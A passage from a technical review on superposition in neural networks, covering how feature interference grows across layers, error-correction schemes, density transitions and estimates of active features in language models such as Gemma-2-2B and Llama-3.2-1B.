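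## The view that networks remove interference before it builds up

The calculations so far cover interference in a single layer, but a language model has dozens, each working on the output of the one before. On the fourth view, the size of the interference in one layer matters less than how much of it is passed on to the next.

### Noise that no layer removes

Each read in the running example contains noise of typical size √(k/d). Suppose the next layer copies all million reads, errors included, along a new set of random directions. The absent features now have small nonzero strengths, so they interfere as well. A read of the new activation vector adds up about m errors, each multiplied by an overlap of about 1/√d, and the typical noise grows by a factor of

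√(m/d)

In the running example, this factor is 15.6. With a single active feature, the noise is 0.016 in the first set of reads, 0.24 in the second and 3.8 in the third, while the signal stays at 1. The number of stored features has no effect on typical interference within one layer, but it determines how fast uncorrected noise grows from layer to layer.

If the layer reused the same evenly spread directions instead of new ones, copying the reads would only rescale the activation vector and leave the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. A layer that computes new features from old ones cannot rely on the ratio staying the same.

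### A threshold in every layer

A threshold can stop this growth. Suppose each layer has one unit per feature, which outputs 1 if the value it reads exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With 32 features active, the layer produces a false activation on fewer than one input in a hundred, so the next layer almost always receives the correct set of active features.

At higher densities, the same mechanism increases interference in the next layer, because each false activation enters that layer as a full-strength feature. The numbers in the table come from applying the earlier formula for false activations at each layer, with new random directions each time. They are expected values, and individual inputs would vary.

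| Layers passed | 32 active at the start | 45 active at the start | 64 active at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 46 | 96 |
| 2 | 32 | 47 | 630 |
| 3 | 32 | 49 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 32 | 62 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 32 | 400 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 32 | 55,000 | 500,000 |

With 64 features active, a single layer makes only 32 errors in a million reads, but two layers later the original features are lost among 100,000 false ones. With 45 active, the same collapse takes nine layers. Depth therefore lowers the number of features that can safely be active only slightly, since 32 remain safe through dozens of layers.

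A plain ReLU, which *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes as an error-correction mechanism, removes only interference that leaves a read below the threshold. Above the threshold, its output rises with its input, so noise in the reads of active features passes through. Two ReLUs can be combined into the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so it removes errors that push a read below 0 or above 1.

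A more serious obstacle is that a layer with features in superposition has far fewer neurons than features, so it cannot apply a separate threshold to each one. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues does not have this problem because it has one ReLU for every feature.

### Correcting errors with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a correction layer that shares its neurons among features. The features are either on or off, and the layer works as follows:

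1. Each feature gets a codeword, a random set of about √(d/k) of the d neurons, with a random sign at each of them.
2. The layer reads every feature and adds the result, with the appropriate sign, to each neuron in that feature's codeword. One d-by-d matrix performs both operations, so the layer never needs m units.
3. Without interference, every neuron would now hold a whole number: 0 if no active feature uses it, and usually +1 or −1 if one does. A staircase function made of eight ReLUs rounds the actual value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
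4. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over the neurons in its codeword, taking the signs into account.

The staircase removes any error smaller than 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it is steep, so an error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 but an error of 0.6 grows to 0.8.

The correction can fail through interference or through collisions. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of about m/√(dk) features, and the read errors of all of them add up there. If each read has the usual noise of √(k/d), the typical error at a neuron is √(m√k/d^1.5). Keeping this below 1/3 limits m to the order of d^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. A collision occurs when three or more active features with the same sign share a neuron and their total exceeds 2. The expected number of neurons that three active features share is of order k^1.5/√d. Hänni and colleagues keep this number small by assuming that k is below d^(1/3),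 which is 16 at a width of 4,096.

The running example stores too many features for this scheme. With 16 features active, a typical neuron would be off by 3.9, and with only one active it would still be off by about 2. Reducing the typical error to 1/3 with 16 active would limit the layer to about 7,300 features, less than twice its width. Hänni and colleagues present their results as asymptotic, and the advantage appears only in much wider layers.

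Stacking only computing layers could let the error grow exponentially. Alternating them with correction layers produces networks that can run deep logical circuits on almost all sufficiently sparse inputs. To compute with m features, of which k are active at once, the alternating network needs a width d of order m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithms. A network of width d can therefore compute with about d^1.5/k³ features, so doubling the number of active features cuts this total to an eighth.

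### Running many circuits at once

A network could run many small circuits side by side, with most of them inactive on any given input, instead of correcting features one by one. Suppose there are T circuits, each q neurons wide in every layer, and z of them are active. The large network is d neurons wide, and Tq is greater than d, so the circuits have to share neurons. Each neuron of a circuit has copies on several neurons of the large network, placed so that any two circuits share few neurons.

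Two kinds of noise matter. The active circuits spill into the neurons of other circuits, which causes noise of typical size

√(zq/d)

This is the random-walk formula again, with zq active neurons in place of k active features. From the second layer onward, noise in the inactive circuits also flows back into the active ones. Each of the T circuits returns a mean squared error of (q/d) × (zq/d), and together they add noise of typical size

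√(zTq²/d²)

at every layer. Over many layers this noise grows with the square root of their number. (Noise can also switch a ReLU on or off at the wrong moment, but that adds nothing beyond the other two terms.)

These figures already assume effective noise removal. Without it, the noise would grow by a factor of √(Tq/d) per layer, as in the example of copied reads. The circuits avoid this because an inactive circuit's neurons stay on the flat part of the ReLU, where a small disturbance has no effect. Noise passes only through neurons that an active circuit is using, since a neuron that passes a signal also passes noise. Each circuit should therefore use only a small fraction of the network's neurons.

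For the returned noise to stay below the signal on a typical input, T must be smaller than about d²/(zq²). A guarantee for every input is stricter. There are roughly T^z possible choices of active circuits, and the largest noise among that many is about √(2z ln T) times the typical size. Apart from constant factors, the limit becomes

T < d²/(z²q² ln T)

so the number of circuits falls with the square of the number active at once. With a width of 4,096, circuits four neurons wide and constant factors set to 1, the network can hold about 1,440 circuits if ten are active and about 430 if twenty are. But 1,024 such circuits would fit with no sharing at all, so at twenty active circuits this way of sharing neurons has lost its advantage.

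Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, since a layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its width. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that this gap is unavoidable for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features. For these tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They also construct networks that come within logarithmic factors of this bound.

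### Signs of error correction in language models

A network that corrects errors should respond strongly to changes along feature directions and weakly to changes in other directions, which are mostly noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by rotating the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measuring how much the activations changed near the end of the model. Small rotations have almost no effect, which researchers call an activation plateau. Hänni and colleagues had already cited plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction.

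The new test compares pure directions with mixtures of two. Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes of the perturbations that break the plateau along each direction alone. For a mixture that just breaks the plateau, let u₁ and u₂ be its components along the two directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the exponent p in

(u₁/a₁)^p + (u₂/a₂)^p = 1

When each direction is measured in units of its own breaking point, only the overall size of the perturbation matters if p is 2. If p is larger, a mixture of directions has to be longer than a perturbation along one direction to have the same effect. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 12% at p = 3 and 41% in the extreme case where each direction has its own independent threshold.

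If the exponent were 2, the response could not favour all the features in superposition. It would depend on a weighted sum of squared reads, Σ wᵢ(fᵢ·v)², where v is the perturbation, fᵢ a feature direction and wᵢ its weight. However many features contribute, this sum reduces to a single d-by-d matrix with at most d special directions. For the three colours in a plane, with equal weights, the squared reads of any vector of length 1 add up to 3/2, so the response would favour none of the colours.

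The researchers checked the method on a small denoising network whose true features they knew. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

An experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls. Contrastive directions are average differences in the model's activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for perturbations that have large effects on later layers. The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder.

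| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Control: differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Control: directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Control: random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of response. The random-prompt control is the most informative because it differs from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval nearly reaches 2 and because the method selects directions for their large effects.

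The preference for pure directions is small. At p = 2.42, an even mixture has to be only about 6% longer than a pure perturbation to have the same effect. The true exponent may be higher, since the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In the small network, directions with a similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to those in the language models.

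Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect some other kind of learned robustness, or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards familiar ones. In preliminary searches for directions with high p, they also found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The main limitation for the question of density is that they perturbed one or two directions at a time on short, ordinary prompts, so the experiment does not show how many active features the correction can handle.

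### A network that shrinks its outputs

A network can also correct for interference by making it less harmful without removing it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Each input was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. When they trained it on squared error, the network handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 about equally well.

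This network uses codewords much like those of Hänni and colleagues, although nobody designed them. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. The other connections are slightly negative, so when only one feature is active, the ReLU keeps neurons outside its codeword at zero. Features that share neurons still leak into each other's outputs.

The network responds to the leakage by scaling every output to about 0.81 of its correct value. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and leaks a fraction ℓ of its signal into each of the 99 other outputs. If the network multiplies all outputs by c, the total error is

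(1 − c)⁴ + 99(cℓ)⁴

This is smallest when (1 − c)/c = (99ℓ⁴)^(1/3). In this simplified account, the best factor is 0.81 if the leak is about 0.11. This factor leaves an error of 0.19 in one output but reduces the errors in 99 others.

Attenuation doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, because both shrink by the same 19%. The best attenuation factor also depends on how many features are active at once. With more active, the interference would be larger and the network would have to shrink its outputs further, but its weights fix the factor at the value that suited its training inputs.

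The experiment is good evidence that training can produce shared codewords. Borobia and colleagues place the experiment in a dispute over an earlier version of the task, where a network that seemed to compute in superposition probably relied on a mixing of inputs built into its targets. The experiment cannot show whether training also produces correction between layers, because its network has only one hidden layer and returned noise first appears in the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would develop anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

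### Decoding in several steps

All these mechanisms rely on a single round of reads. A stronger remedy uses that first round to estimate which features are active, subtracts their contribution from the activation vector, and then reads what remains.

This method recovers the weak green that the ReLU lost in the earlier example of three colours in a plane. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the first reads are 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green. The decoder subtracts 0.8 of the red direction, and the remaining vector gives a read of 0.3 for green. It then subtracts 0.3 of the green direction, which gives a further read of 0.15 for red and raises the red estimate to 0.95. The next step raises the green estimate to 0.375. The estimates converge on the correct values of 1 and 0.4.

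This procedure is called matching pursuit. Other methods update all the estimates at once and then set the small ones to zero. The best of these decoders are the compressed-sensing methods mentioned earlier, which can recover every set of k features at a width roughly proportional to k instead of k². Shi and colleagues note that this guarantee depends on the directions as well as the decoder. Any small group of directions must combine without much distortion of length. Suitable random directions have this property, but someone would have to check whether a trained network's directions do.

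*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can perform a computation closely related to these steps. The transformer receives a series of measurements in its prompt and has to find the few nonzero strengths that explain them. In each layer, the attention step compares the current estimate with the measurements and corrects it, and the ReLU step then sets small values to zero. With suitable weights, the error falls exponentially with the number of layers.

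The proof shows that a transformer layer has the necessary operations, but its setting differs from superposition because the transformer keeps a separate coordinate for each candidate strength. Its activation vector is therefore wider than the list of candidates, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions could not hold a million estimates this way. The theorem also requires the number of measurements to grow with the square of the number of nonzero strengths, so it does not establish the advantage over linear readouts that makes iterative decoding attractive.

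Vompa tested whether iterative decoding recovers more from real activations. He trained sparse autoencoders with one step or several on a layer each of Qwen3-4B, a language model, and CLIP, an image model. Each autoencoder could use at most 32 features at a time. He then put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured how much its loss increased.

| Decoder | Increase in loss, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
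|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Joint updates, 4 steps | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Joint updates, 16 steps | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Matching pursuit removed more than half of the damage in both models, but in the language model, additional rounds of joint updates made the result worse than a single step. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong activations in Qwen3-4B, which matching pursuit subtracts first. The comparison suggests that activations contain information that one round of reads misses. However, the iterative decoder is an outside tool, and it is unknown whether the model's own later layers refine their estimates this way. Vompa calls the link to the workings of language models speculative.

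Removing interference lets a network handle more active features, but every known method, including iterative decoding, still fails when too many are active. Each step of iterative decoding is an ordinary read, so the first step has to identify some of the active features correctly despite interference from all the others. No decoder of any depth can recover every set of k active features once 2k exceeds the network's width d. Two such sets can together contain more than d directions, so some combination of one set produces exactly the same activation vector as a different combination of the other. At a width of 4,096, this happens above 2,048 active features. Only an ideal decoder could reach that limit, and the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues are designed for fewer than 16 active features at the same width.

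## How the balance shifts as inputs become denser

The density of the training data influences how many features a layer stores and how much their directions overlap. Training on dense data can reduce interference because the layer drops most of its features. But after training, the directions and thresholds are fixed, so an unusually dense input to a layer trained on sparse data increases interference.

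### What a layer stores when its training data are dense

In the toy model, superposition decreases as the training data become denser. Elhage and colleagues first show this with five features of different importance in a two-dimensional layer. When each feature is active on 10% of inputs, the layer stores all five as a pentagon. At 20%, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. When every feature is active on every input, it stores the two most important features in orthogonal directions and does not represent the other three.

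Larger models behave similarly. With 20 features in five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition affects the least important features first and the most important ones only when the data is very sparse. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the layer uses half a dimension per feature over a wide range of densities, because it arranges the features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

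Two features in a single dimension are enough to show why density matters. The layer can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions. Suppose the features are equally important and independent, each active with probability p at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dropped feature costs its variance, p/3 − p²/4, since the layer can still output its average value. An opposite pair causes errors only when both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the strength of the weaker feature, and the average total squared error is p²/3. The opposite pair is better if

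p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which means that p must be below 4/7, or about 57%. Guo and colleagues use the same comparison to show that, when features are independent and rarely active, a layer always does better with some superposition than with none.

Correlated features can merge instead of disappearing. Elhage and colleagues trained a layer on three pairs of features that were always active together within each pair. On sparse data, the six features formed a hexagon, with paired features next to each other. As density increased, the paired features moved closer until each pair shared one direction, which represents their combined strength but not the difference between them. On very dense data, the layer kept only the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

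The density at which superposition stops dominating depends on how many features the layer has per dimension. In Elimadi's toy experiments, models drop most features when each is active on 30% or more of inputs, and store all of them with negligible loss when each is active on 2% or fewer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares layers with two, four and eight features per dimension, and finds that superposition dominates at higher densities when that ratio is higher.

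The same paper describes how slow training can look like superposition when an experiment trains for the same number of steps at every density. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. In a configuration with enough dimensions for every feature, sparse data seemed to produce superposition after 1,500 training steps, but after 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension.

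### The transition from partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues studied the change on a larger scale by varying the width of the layer in the experiment described earlier, which had 10,000 features with 50 active on average. In narrow layers, some feature directions had ordinary lengths and the rest had lengths close to zero. The layer had stored some features and dropped the others, even though all of them had the same statistics. They call this partial representation. As the width increased, the share of features stored rose continuously until it reached 100% at what they call the critical width. Wider layers showed full representation, in which all the directions had nearly the same length.

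Superposition occurred on both sides of the transition, since even the narrow layers stored more features than they had dimensions. The number of stored features per dimension peaked around the critical width.

The transition comes from a trade-off between two costs. Dropping a feature costs about k/m times the mean squared strength, however wide the layer is. Storing it causes interference, which increases with k and decreases with width. Balancing the two gives a critical width of order

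k ln(m/k)

As a layer narrows, it starts dropping features at about twice the width where storing one feature causes as much error as dropping it, because each stored feature also adds interference to all the others.

For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the predicted constant in front of k ln(m/k) is 1, which gives a critical width of about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000. The trained models represented all the features at widths of about 350 and above, so the formula's estimate is roughly right but somewhat low.

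With strengths like these, the running example would reach the transition at about 545 active features, or about 400 if the formula is off by the same margin as in the experiment. Both numbers are above the point at which false activations become as numerous as true ones, which is 71 active features with a threshold of 0.5 and 230 with the best threshold. Training can therefore favour storing all million features even when most of the outputs above zero are false. This is because training minimises squared error, so a small false output adds little to the loss, and strong features still produce clear outputs.

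Guo and colleagues point out that the width needed to identify active features with a single threshold also grows as k log(m/k). Despite the shared growth rate, the rule for a threshold of 0.5 allows only 37 active features at the size of the running example, less than a tenth of the number at the training transition.

If training data are denser than the transition, the layer drops just enough features to limit the interference among those it keeps. The theory gives a rough estimate of the number kept:

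stored features ≈ d × m / (k ln(m/k))

If 1,000 features were active on an average input in the running example, the layer would keep about 590,000 of the million features, and about 590 of those would be active on average. When some features are more frequent than others, the layer drops the rarest first. A network trained on dense data may therefore have moderate interference and still fail on rare features, because it has no direction for them.

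Evidence from language models is indirect. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the narrow models were below a critical width that also grows as k log(m/k), their error levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

### Why the error grows linearly and then quadratically

In a layer much narrower than the critical width, most active features have no direction, and each adds its full squared strength to the error. The total squared error on an input is then about k times the mean squared strength and depends only weakly on the width.

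Above the critical width, every feature has a direction, and the bias and ReLU remove most of the interference at absent features. Most of the remaining error is at the k active features, each of which has noise with a variance proportional to k/d. The total is therefore proportional to

k × (k/d) = k²/d

Doubling the number of active features doubles both the number of affected reads and the noise variance in each.

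The full formula also contains a logarithm, which comes from the bias. To keep nearly all the absent features at zero, the bias must be several times the typical interference, about √(2 ln(m/k)) times in the limit of very sparse inputs. Larger weights make up for what this bias subtracts from active features only on average, which leaves errors for features that are stronger or weaker than average. If V is the variance of the active strengths, the total squared error on an input approaches

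2V × (k²/d) × ln(m/k)

For strengths between 0 and 2, V is 1/3. With 10,000 features, increasing the number of active features from 50 to 100 multiplies this error by about 3.5 instead of 4, because the logarithm falls from 5.3 to 4.6. Measurements on the trained models agreed well with the linear law for narrow layers and with this nearly quadratic law for wide ones.

The formula predicts the effect of V less reliably. It implies that the critical width shrinks to zero when all active features have the same strength, but in the experiments the critical width increased as the strengths became more equal.

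### A trained layer meets a denser input

The error laws apply to layers trained separately at each density, but a trained layer can't drop features or change its biases when a dense input arrives. Suppose the layer in the running example has a threshold of 0.5, which works almost perfectly with 32 active features, and then receives an input with 128 active features.

The result depends on whether the network rescales its activation vector to a fixed length before reading it, as many networks do. With random directions, the vector's length before any rescaling grows as the square root of the number of active features, so it doubles between 32 and 128 active features. The table compares the two designs, with the rescaled signal set to 1 at 32 active features.

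| Active features, k | False, no rescaling | Missed, no rescaling | Signal after rescaling | False, with rescaling | Missed, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.008 | less than 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.008 | less than 0.001 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| 96 | 550 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.008 | 18 |
| 128 | 2,300 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 64 |
| 256 | 23,000 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.008 | 244 |

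Without rescaling, the signal stays at 1 while the typical interference doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. With 128 active features, the layer detects almost all of them but also produces about 18 false activations for every true one. With rescaling, the interference stays at 0.09 but the signal falls to 0.5, exactly at the threshold. Interference then pushes about half of the active features below the threshold, so the layer misses them, while false activations stay as rare as before.

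Rescaling multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, as Vompa notes, so their ratio is unchanged and the features are no easier to tell apart. In his simulations, a layer succeeds if any threshold separates the active features from the absent ones, so rescaling doesn't affect whether it succeeds. Rescaling matters here because the threshold is fixed.

Keeping the threshold at 0.5 after rescaling is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5√(k/32) on the original reads, which is 1.0 at 128 active features. The best threshold at that density is about 0.78, which would give 19 errors in total, compared with 64 with rescaling and 2,300 without. Rescaling correctly raises the effective threshold on denser inputs, but it raises it too much.

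The two kinds of error also affect later layers differently. If each unit outputs 1 when its read exceeds the threshold, the layer without rescaling passes on about 2,400 active features, and the next layer fails completely. The layer with rescaling passes on about 64, of which the next layer misses fewer than one on average. With rescaling, the network permanently loses half of the original features, but the errors don't compound in later layers.

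### Which case fits a transformer

Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by the root mean square of its entries, giving it a length of √d. They usually apply it before each attention or feed-forward block. If the units in those blocks have fixed biases, rescaling describes these models better, and the first sign of an overly dense input should be missing features. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has no normalisation, so it should produce false activations instead.

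However, RMSNorm rescales the whole vector, including parts that don't depend on the number of active features. Suppose every input contains a strong component with a squared length of 1,000, while 32 active features have a combined squared length of 32, and the biases cancel the component's effect on each read. Going from 32 to 128 active features then lengthens the vector by less than 5%. The signal falls only to 0.96, and about 1,550 absent features cross the threshold. A transformer with such a component would behave almost as if it had no normalisation.

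The kind of error a transformer with RMSNorm makes on dense inputs also depends on where its threshold comes from. Some of these transformers have no explicit biases, so the threshold might come from a feature that is always active and lowers the other reads. RMSNorm would shrink this feature along with all the others. At 128 active features, the effective threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the 2,300 false activations would return.

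### Variation in density between inputs

The number of active features, k, varies from input to input, so the average number of errors can be much higher than the number of errors at the average k. If each of a million features activates independently and 32 are active on average, k has a standard deviation of about 5.7. In the running example without rescaling, this variation raises the expected number of false activations from 0.008 to about 0.08. Most of the increase comes from inputs with more than 40 active features.

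A few very dense inputs have a much larger effect. Suppose that 90% of inputs have 32 active features and the other 10% have 128. The average number of active features is about 42, for which the formula gives 0.35 false activations. The true average number of false activations is about 230, nearly all of them from the dense 10%. With rescaling, the same inputs would cause an average of 6.4 missed features.

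Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this spread on trained layers. They kept the average number of active features, k, at 20 and increased its variance up to 200, ten times the value for independent features. Above the critical width, the error grew roughly in proportion to the variance, and the critical width also increased. In narrow layers that drop most features, the spread made little difference.

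The k²/d law explains much of this. The average of k² equals the square of the average k plus the variance of k, so when the average k is 20, raising the variance from 20 to 200 raises the average of k² from 420 to 600. A single bias also has to work for both sparse and dense inputs. Guo and colleagues trained a new model for each spread, so each bias could adapt to its mix of sparse and dense inputs. A model tuned only to the average density would do worse.

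More spread isn't always harmful, though. In the extreme case, the features are either all active or all inactive, and a single direction can represent which.

### Training at one density and testing at another

Guo and colleagues measured each model's error on the kind of data it had trained on, but their approximation can also be used to estimate how much the error grows when inputs are denser than the training data. For a wide layer trained with 50 of 10,000 features active, the estimated best bias is about 2.4 times the typical interference. On an input with 200 active features, the interference doubles, so the same bias is only 1.2 times its typical size. The total squared error is then about 22 times its value at 50 active features, whereas a layer trained with 200 active features would have about 13 times that value. In the mismatched layer, the error at absent features increases about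 100-fold, and its share of the total rises from 13% to 64%. These estimates assume independent features and no normalisation.

Few experiments vary the two densities separately. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) re-examines the disputed earlier version of the task of applying a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. The researchers trained networks at different densities and then tested each one across the whole range. The networks fell into two types:

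- Networks trained with each input active at most about 5% of the time responded to all 100 inputs in much the same way. They performed well on sparse test inputs and less well on dense ones.
- Networks trained with each input active at least about 20% of the time gave one neuron each to half the inputs and approximated the rest with a constant offset. Their error per active input was constant on sparse test inputs and lower on dense ones.

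An earlier study by Braun and colleagues tested each network only at the density it was trained on. Each point on the performance curve therefore came from a different network, which made performance seem less dependent on density than it was.

The results support the distinction between training density and test density. They are weak evidence about interference, though, because the sparsely trained networks' low error probably came from the mixing of inputs in their targets. The test also measured overall error, which doesn't separate false activations from missed features. A cleaner test, which nobody appears to have published, would train Elhage and colleagues' toy model at one density, hold its weights fixed, and count both kinds of error on denser inputs, with and without rescaling.

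Unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily dense either. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the less familiar an input is to a language model, the sparser the model's final-layer activations are. The proposed explanation is that training gradually spreads familiar patterns over more dimensions, and that this process is incomplete for unfamiliar ones. Sparsity here means that only a few of the vector's d entries are large. This is different from having few active features, because a single feature can spread over every entry, and many features can add up to a vector with only a few large entries. The finding therefore doesn't show that k falls on unfamiliar inputs, but it is a reason not to assume that k rises.

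## Whether trained language models reach an interference-dominated regime

To calculate the interference in a real model, a researcher needs the layer's width, the overlaps between its feature directions, and the number and strength of the features active on each input. The width of any open model is public. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* lists a width of 4,096 for Llama 3 8B, the same as in the running example. Overlaps are harder to measure because nobody has a list of a model's true features, and the number of active features is the most uncertain quantity.

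### Overlaps in trained models

Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap at the output end of language models falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. They also found that the part of the loss related to model size falls roughly as 1/d^0.91. Their toy model predicts an exponent of 1 when the layer stores every feature and interference causes most of the remaining error. The closeness of the two exponents suggests that interference raises language models' loss even on ordinary text. But wider models usually also have more layers, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width.

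Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the overlap between embeddings, the input vectors that represent vocabulary items, in dozens of open models. For each model, Guha calculated the mean overlap across all pairs of embeddings plus two standard deviations. This value was below 0.1 in one group, mostly wider models. Random directions would give about 0.07 at a width of 768 and 0.03 at a width of 4,096. In the other group, the value was above 0.2, and the mean alone was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Guha concludes that this second group doesn't use superposition for its embeddings. However, a high mean can also come from a single component that all the embeddings share, which later layers could subtract.

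Even in the first group, the mean overlap was slightly positive. The shift is visible only in enlarged plots, but even a mean overlap of 0.002 matters when many features are active, so Guha's data don't rule out a systematic component of the interference. The data also describe embeddings of vocabulary items, and Guha offers the extension to internal features as a hypothesis.

Borobia and colleagues come closer to internal features by analysing 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of a model's feed-forward layers. For each set, they calculated the mean squared interference per pair of features under the best linear readout and divided it by the Welch value. The ratios ranged from 1.006 to 1.20, compared with at most 1.0005 for random directions. Since typical interference depends on the square root of this ratio, it is at most about 10%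 higher in the trained sets than in random ones. Interference could be somewhat higher if features are read out with plain inner products instead of the best linear readout.

Borobia and colleagues show that random directions give a ratio even closer to 1 than trained features do, so a ratio close to 1 is not a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement, contrary to some earlier work. The excess above 1 measures how unevenly the features share the layer's dimensions. This unevenness seems to come from what the model has learned, since autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised model had ratios of only 1.004 to 1.007.

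These measurements support using √(k/d) for the size of random interference in real layers. They don't show whether the contributions cancel, because squaring the overlaps removes their signs.

### How many features are active

Researchers usually estimate k by counting a sparse autoencoder's active latents, the dictionary entries with nonzero strength at a given token. But the people who train the autoencoder choose this number, directly or through a penalty on activity, so the published counts are partly design choices.

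| Model and layer | Width, d | Active latents per token | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one layer | 768 | about 40 | Training setting of Costa and Tolooshams |
| Qwen3-4B, one layer | 2,560 | at most 32 | Limit set by Vompa |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | 2,048 | about 200 | Comparison of many settings |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 2,304 | about 200 | Comparison of many settings |
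| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 200–250 | Comparison of many settings |

The last three rows come from *Sparse but Wrong*, which examines how many latents an autoencoder should be allowed to activate. Choosing the number that gives the best reconstruction for its sparsity can favour the wrong features. In a test with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, the researchers allowed an autoencoder only five active latents. It learned mixtures of correlated features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct directions and the same limit.

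Mixing also makes the latents overlap more, because several of them contain the same feature. The researchers therefore trained autoencoders with many different numbers of active latents and looked for the number that gave the least overlap. In the test with known features, this gave the correct number, 11. In the language models, overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and the latents were also most useful for detecting known properties of text at around 200. Most published autoencoders for these models allow fewer than 100.

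Even 200 may not be the true k. When the researchers gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 known features, the best setting fell from 11 to about 7.6, because the dictionary had no entries for the rarer features. The language-model autoencoders had 32,768 latents, so they could miss many active features in the same way if a model stores a million. The method also favours dictionaries with little overlap, so it could mislead if the model gives positive overlaps to features that occur together. The researchers consider the method more reliable for ruling out low settings than for finding an exact value.

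A set of latents can also be useful without matching the features that the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Real widths and counts in the formulas

The next table applies the random-walk formulas to some of these counts, assuming random directions, active features of strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The column for the error-free limit uses the rule k < d/(8 ln m), with m from 32,768 to a billion.

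| Layer | k | Typical interference | Error-free limit on k | False activations per true one, m = 32,768 | Same, m = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 40 | 0.23 | 9 to 5 | 12 | 360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 0.31 | 25 to 12 | 9 | 290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 0.21 | 28 to 14 | 3 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 250 | 0.33 | 28 to 14 | 9 | 280 |

In every row, the signal in a single read is three to five times the typical interference, so none of these layers is in the interference-dominated regime by the strict definition. But every count is well above the error-free limit, and false activations outnumber true ones even with the smallest dictionary. All the layers are therefore in the regime on ordinary text by the looser definition, which counts errors.

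Better thresholds help, but Gemma-2-2B would still be in the interference-dominated regime at 250 active features. With the best threshold, errors become as numerous as correct responses at about 208 active features if m is 32,768, at 121 if m is a million, and at 68 if m is a billion. At 100 active features, the layer would stay outside the regime if m is 32,768 or a million.

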